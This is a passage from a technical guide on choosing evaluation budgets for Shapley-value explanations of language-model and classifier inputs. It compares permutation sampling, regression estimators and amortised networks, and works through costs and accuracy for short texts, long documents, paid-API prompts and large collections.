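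Few libraries choose the budget from the data, but the R package kernelshap, designed for tables rather than text, does. Its function *permshap* returns exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it samples until the estimates are precise enough and reports their standard errors. For the package's regression function, the manual lists a tolerance of 0.005 and a maximum of 100 rounds of paired sampling. shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, includes a worked example on sentiment analysis and is a good place to look for newer estimators.

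### What studies of language models have used

Published studies tend to set their own budgets. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt change five language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided instruction files for AI agents into units such as rules, examples and scripts. The SkillShapley study covered earlier used whole instruction steps as its units.

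| Study | Players | Budget per explanation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Belinkov | Words in two sentences | 25 orderings | Captum's default |
| Malmqvist | 100 adjectives | 200 coalitions | A compromise that still finds large effects |
| Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues | Question tokens and groups of image patches | 1,500 coalitions | The estimates were stable |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 to 11 instruction steps | 243 to 363 coalitions | Each coalition requires running an agent |
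| Li and colleagues | 16 to 49 instruction units | 12 orderings, 8 tasks each | Full evaluation takes too many agent runs |

Malmqvist's budget is only about twice the number of players, so estimates for single questions are noisy. However, the study averages over 285 questions and reports that statistical tests confirmed the ten strongest adjectives for every model.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the rest of the ranking. For phi-3, the smallest model, the top ten adjectives account for 13% of the total measured influence, compared with 10% if all adjectives were equally influential. Its rankings on two sets of questions are almost uncorrelated (0.002). This pattern could come from sampling noise or, as Malmqvist concludes, from the influential adjectives depending on the task. Repeating the calculation on the same questions with a new seed would distinguish between these explanations.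 Noise is a less likely explanation for Llama-3-70b's results on the main question set, where the top ten adjectives account for 29%.

The published code also includes an optional script for correcting extreme values, with a default threshold of 1,000. Answers in this study score 0 or 1, so no Shapley value can exceed 1 in magnitude. An estimate above 1,000 would point to a nearly singular regression, and replacing the estimate would not fix the regression.

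In follow-up tests with five adjectives, Malmqvist sampled 100 coalitions per question. Five adjectives form only 32 coalitions, so evaluating each one once would have given exact values with about a third of the calls. The extra calls would make sense if the purpose was to average out randomness in the answers.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues needed far fewer evaluations than they used, because they wanted one score per question rather than accurate values for every token. Scores from 200 coalitions correlated at more than 0.99 with scores from 1,500. Errors in individual token values partly cancel when averaged, so the number of evaluations that is enough for such a score can be too small to rank tokens reliably.

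**Agent instructions.** Liu and colleagues ran each version of the instructions on three tasks, so v could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They set the budget at 3n² versions and could check the results against exact values computed from all 512 to 2,048 possible versions. With nine steps, 3n² is almost half of all versions, and running the rest removes the sampling error.

Li and colleagues calculate that 50 units, ten orderings, 40 tasks and two ways of removing text would take 40,800 agent runs. They reduce this by testing each ordering on eight tasks and stopping once the score is within 0.05 of the score for the complete instructions. If early stopping leaves a fifth of the intermediate steps to run, their formula gives 1,856 runs. They use the same eight tasks throughout an ordering, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel when they subtract one score from the next. Reusing tasks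 this way is worth copying whenever v is an average over test cases.

Their result for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, shows how little information such a budget can provide. The estimated values of the instruction units add up to 0.052. With 12 orderings and eight tasks each, that is a net gain of five solved tasks out of 96, spread over 48 units. The agent already solved about 90% of the tasks with only the instructions' short description, so many orderings probably stopped immediately and gave every unit zero. It is therefore unsurprising that a tenth of the units received all the credit.

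Even so, the scores were useful for shortening instructions. Across the four benchmarks, deleting the lowest-scoring units preserved performance better than choosing units by leave-one-out scores, a language model's judgement or random order. The scores are computed only from orderings that keep the instructions coherent, so they differ from ordinary Shapley values.

TokenSHAP gives every coalition the same weight, so with all coalitions included it computes the Banzhaf value, although Malmqvist describes it as a Monte Carlo estimator of Shapley values. The two values agree when tokens interact only in pairs, so both are −3, 0.5 and 1.5 for "not very good" in the original example. In the altered example, where the full phrase scores 2, the Banzhaf values are −2.25, 1.25 and 2.25, while the Shapley values are −2, 1.5 and 2.5.

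The gap between Shapley and Banzhaf values widens as more tokens interact. If an effect requires k tokens together, each token's Shapley value is 1/k of the effect and its Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of it. For five tokens, these shares are a fifth and a sixteenth. TokenSHAP's scores therefore need not add up to the change in output.

### A 20-token classifier input

At the speed assumed in the earlier worked budget, a 20-token text takes 1.7 milliseconds per evaluation. Evaluating all 1,048,576 coalitions takes about 30 minutes, which is acceptable for a few important texts but not for routine use.

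Using words as players may make the exact calculation practical. If the 20 tokens form 15 words, there are 32,768 coalitions, which take 56 seconds to evaluate. Exact calculation over words is the best option when nobody needs separate scores for word fragments.

For scoring individual tokens, I recommend Leverage SHAP with complements and 2,000 evaluations, which take 3.4 seconds. This gives 999 pairs for 19 unknowns, enough for the regression's error formula to be reliable. The same budget allows about 105 orderings, which will usually be less accurate. If estimates from two halves of the sample differ by more than the user can accept, the user can apply OddSHAP or RegressionMSR to the stored outputs, although OddSHAP is designed for complementary pairs. At this length, the user can also calculate the values exactly if any doubt remains.

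### A 500-token document

At the same speed per token, one pass now takes 42.5 milliseconds. Suppose the document has 25 sentences of 20 tokens each. Scoring every token is possible, but scoring sentences before words takes much less time:

| Step | Players | Evaluations, 40 per player | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at once | 500 | 20,000 | 14 minutes |
| Sentences only | 25 | 1,000 | 43 seconds |
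| Tokens in the top five sentences, with each other sentence as one player | 120 | 4,800 | 3.4 minutes |

The last two steps together take just over four minutes. They suit most requests to explain a document, because few readers want to compare 500 numbers. Leverage SHAP with complements is again a good default for both.

Words with opposing effects can cancel out in a sentence's score, so anyone looking for a particular kind of word, such as names in a hiring model's input, should make those words separate players from the start.

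If every token needs a score, a pilot run of 5,000 paired evaluations is useful and takes about 3.5 minutes. Permutation sampling is worth considering if the ranking of all the tokens in the text matters, or if the model reads from left to right and the software can reuse earlier results.

### A long prompt to a paid model

For example, a 2,000-token prompt might have 80 sentences and produce an answer of about 200 tokens, at a price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Deleting absent sentences leaves 1,000 tokens of the prompt on average, so each evaluation costs about $0.002 and 800 evaluations cost about $1.60.

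A budget of 10n evaluations is enough for either a regression or about ten orderings. The regression is clearly preferable if the provider returns only text, because it is less sensitive to random differences between generated answers. If the similarity score for one coalition has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the noise alone gives each sentence's estimated Shapley value a standard error of about 0.045 with ten orderings and 0.012 with a paired regression.

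Even an error of 0.012 may be too large. If similarity rises from 0.2 for the empty prompt to 1 for the full prompt, the average sentence is worth 0.01, so the regression can identify sentences worth several times the average but cannot rank the rest. Halving the error takes 3,200 evaluations and costs $6.40. Merging neighbouring sentences into 20 paragraphs may be a better use of the money, since the average paragraph would be worth 0.04.

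If the provider can score a fixed answer by its log-probability, this noise disappears. The 200 answer tokens are also billed as input rather than output, which lowers the price of 800 evaluations to about $0.96.

### Thousands of inputs to one model

For a large collection of texts, we can train a second network to predict Shapley values directly. This approach, called amortisation, takes a lot of computation once, for training, but very little for each later explanation.

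**Training on sampled estimates.** Yang and colleagues added a layer to BERT that outputs one score per token. They trained it to minimise the squared difference between these scores and Shapley values estimated from 25 sampled orderings. The network scores a new text in under 50 milliseconds. The rank correlation between its scores and the 25-ordering estimates is 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI.

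Those correlations are modest. On Yelp, three orderings reach 0.60, and on MNLI two orderings reach 0.41, with no training at all. This gives a simple way to calculate when the training pays off:

$$\text{break-even number of texts}=\text{training texts}\times\frac{\text{orderings per training text}}{\text{orderings that reach the same accuracy}}$$

Yang and colleagues trained on about 20,000 Yelp reviews, though their learning curve suggests that 5,000 would do nearly as well. With 5,000 reviews, the break-even point is 5,000 × 25/3, or about 42,000 texts. With all 20,000, it is about 167,000. For MNLI, with 7,852 training texts, it is about 98,000. The actual numbers are slightly higher because the formula leaves out the time for training and running the network.

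Using 25 orderings for every text is far more accurate than using the network. Comparing the two would make amortisation look much better, with a break-even point of only 5,000 texts, but the comparison is fair only to someone who would otherwise have used 25 orderings without needing that accuracy.

When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the same data from different random starting points, the rankings from two networks had a correlation of about 0.77. The Yelp network reached a correlation of 0.50 with the reference on film-review sentences, a kind of text it had not seen in training. Yang and colleagues still advise against explaining unfamiliar kinds of text without checking the results.

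They also combined the network's prediction with a few sampled orderings:

| Orderings | MNLI, orderings alone | MNLI, with network | Yelp, orderings alone | Yelp, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The network helps most when there are few orderings, and it helps little with five. The algorithm adds the network's prediction to the contributions from K orderings and divides the sum by K. If the predicted scores add up to the right total, the combined scores are too large by a factor of (K+1)/K, which is 1.5 for two orderings. This does not affect rankings, but anyone who needs the values themselves should divide by K+1 instead.

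**Training through the regression.** FastSHAP needs no precomputed Shapley values. It trains a network to output scores φ̂ᵢ(x) for any input x by minimising KernelSHAP's squared error over many inputs and coalitions:

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_S\Bigl[v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Bigr]^2$$

Here vₓ is the value function for input x, and the program draws S with KernelSHAP's probabilities. It shifts each input's scores to have the right total. For a single input, the minimum is at the Shapley values, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough training would learn them for every input.

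FastSHAP did poorly when Yang and colleagues adapted it to text. Training took three days on an A100, and the correlations with the reference were 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. Both BERT models had to fit in memory, which limited training to one text at a time and 32 coalitions per text. Yang and colleagues argue that this amounts to learning 32-coalition KernelSHAP estimates, which are very unreliable.

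That argument seems too pessimistic about the method. If the program draws new coalitions each time it returns to a text, 30 passes through the data use 960 coalitions per text, and random errors also average out across similar texts. The reported unstable training is a more likely cause, so the result is stronger evidence about this setup than about the objective.

Seq2SHAP, which Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues introduced in 2026, handles inputs of varying length and questions about images. It evaluates 512 coalitions for each training example, computes KernelSHAP estimates from them, and trains a small transformer to predict those estimates from the explained model's internal results. Because it needs these internal results, Seq2SHAP cannot explain a model available only through a paid interface.

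Seq2SHAP takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. Its scores for whole questions have a correlation of about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. Preparing its training data, with 512 coalitions for each of roughly 9,760 examples, takes about 5 million model runs, or 22 hours at the measured speed. Seq2SHAP makes up that time after about 3,400 questions if the alternative is KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. But KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions takes only 3.3 seconds per question and was slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP, which would need about 25,000 questions to save time over it.

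Training estimates that take less computation could lower these numbers. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues describe their estimates as noisy but approximately unbiased, and a network needs that lack of bias to average out the errors. For 20,000 reviews with two orderings each, the formula above gives a break-even point of about 13,000 texts. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the network would be as accurate.

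For 10,000 reviews of 70 tokens each, at about 6 milliseconds per pass, sampling three orderings per review takes 3.5 hours in total, and sampling 25 takes about 28 hours. Training a network to predict the Shapley values would first require computing 25 orderings for each of 5,000 training reviews, which takes 14 hours. I would therefore sample each review directly for a job of this size.

To find which words matter across the whole collection, one ordering and its reverse per review are enough to start with, and take 2.3 hours. The estimates for a single review will be noisy, but the average for a word that appears in 400 reviews has only a twentieth of the sampling error of a single review's estimate. A network's errors on that word might recur in every review, in which case averaging would not remove them.

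Amortisation becomes attractive when there are many tens of thousands of texts to explain, or when a user is waiting for the explanation. A sensible check is to keep a few hundred texts out of the training set, estimate their Shapley values with many orderings, and compare the amortised values with those estimates. Changing the explained model means computing new training estimates and repeating the check.

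### When permutation sampling is worth the extra evaluations

Regression is usually more accurate for the same number of evaluations, so it is the default in most of these recommendations. Permutation sampling has practical advantages that can outweigh the difference in accuracy.

With complete orderings it is unbiased at any sample size, which matters most for averages over many texts and for training an amortised network.

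Sampling orderings also makes error bars simpler to compute than fitting a regression does. Captum returns only each token's mean contribution, but calling it K times with one ordering each and keeping the results gives the standard deviation as well. SHAP's permutation explainer has an option for error bounds.

Sampling orderings gives a token with no effect a contribution of exactly zero. An auditor checking whether a classifier ignores a person's name can therefore treat a nonzero contribution as proof that the name affected the output for some coalition, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. With KernelSHAP, a small nonzero score could come from the effects of other words. The test is reliable only if removing the name leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so replacing the name with a placeholder works better than deleting it.

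Permutation sampling suits jobs that might run out of money or time, because it gives usable estimates after every completed ordering. One ordering of a 500-token document takes 501 evaluations and gives a noisy but unbiased estimate for every token, with no linear system to solve. A paired regression does have to solve one, and it needs at least 1,000 evaluations, including the empty and full inputs, before the solution is unique.
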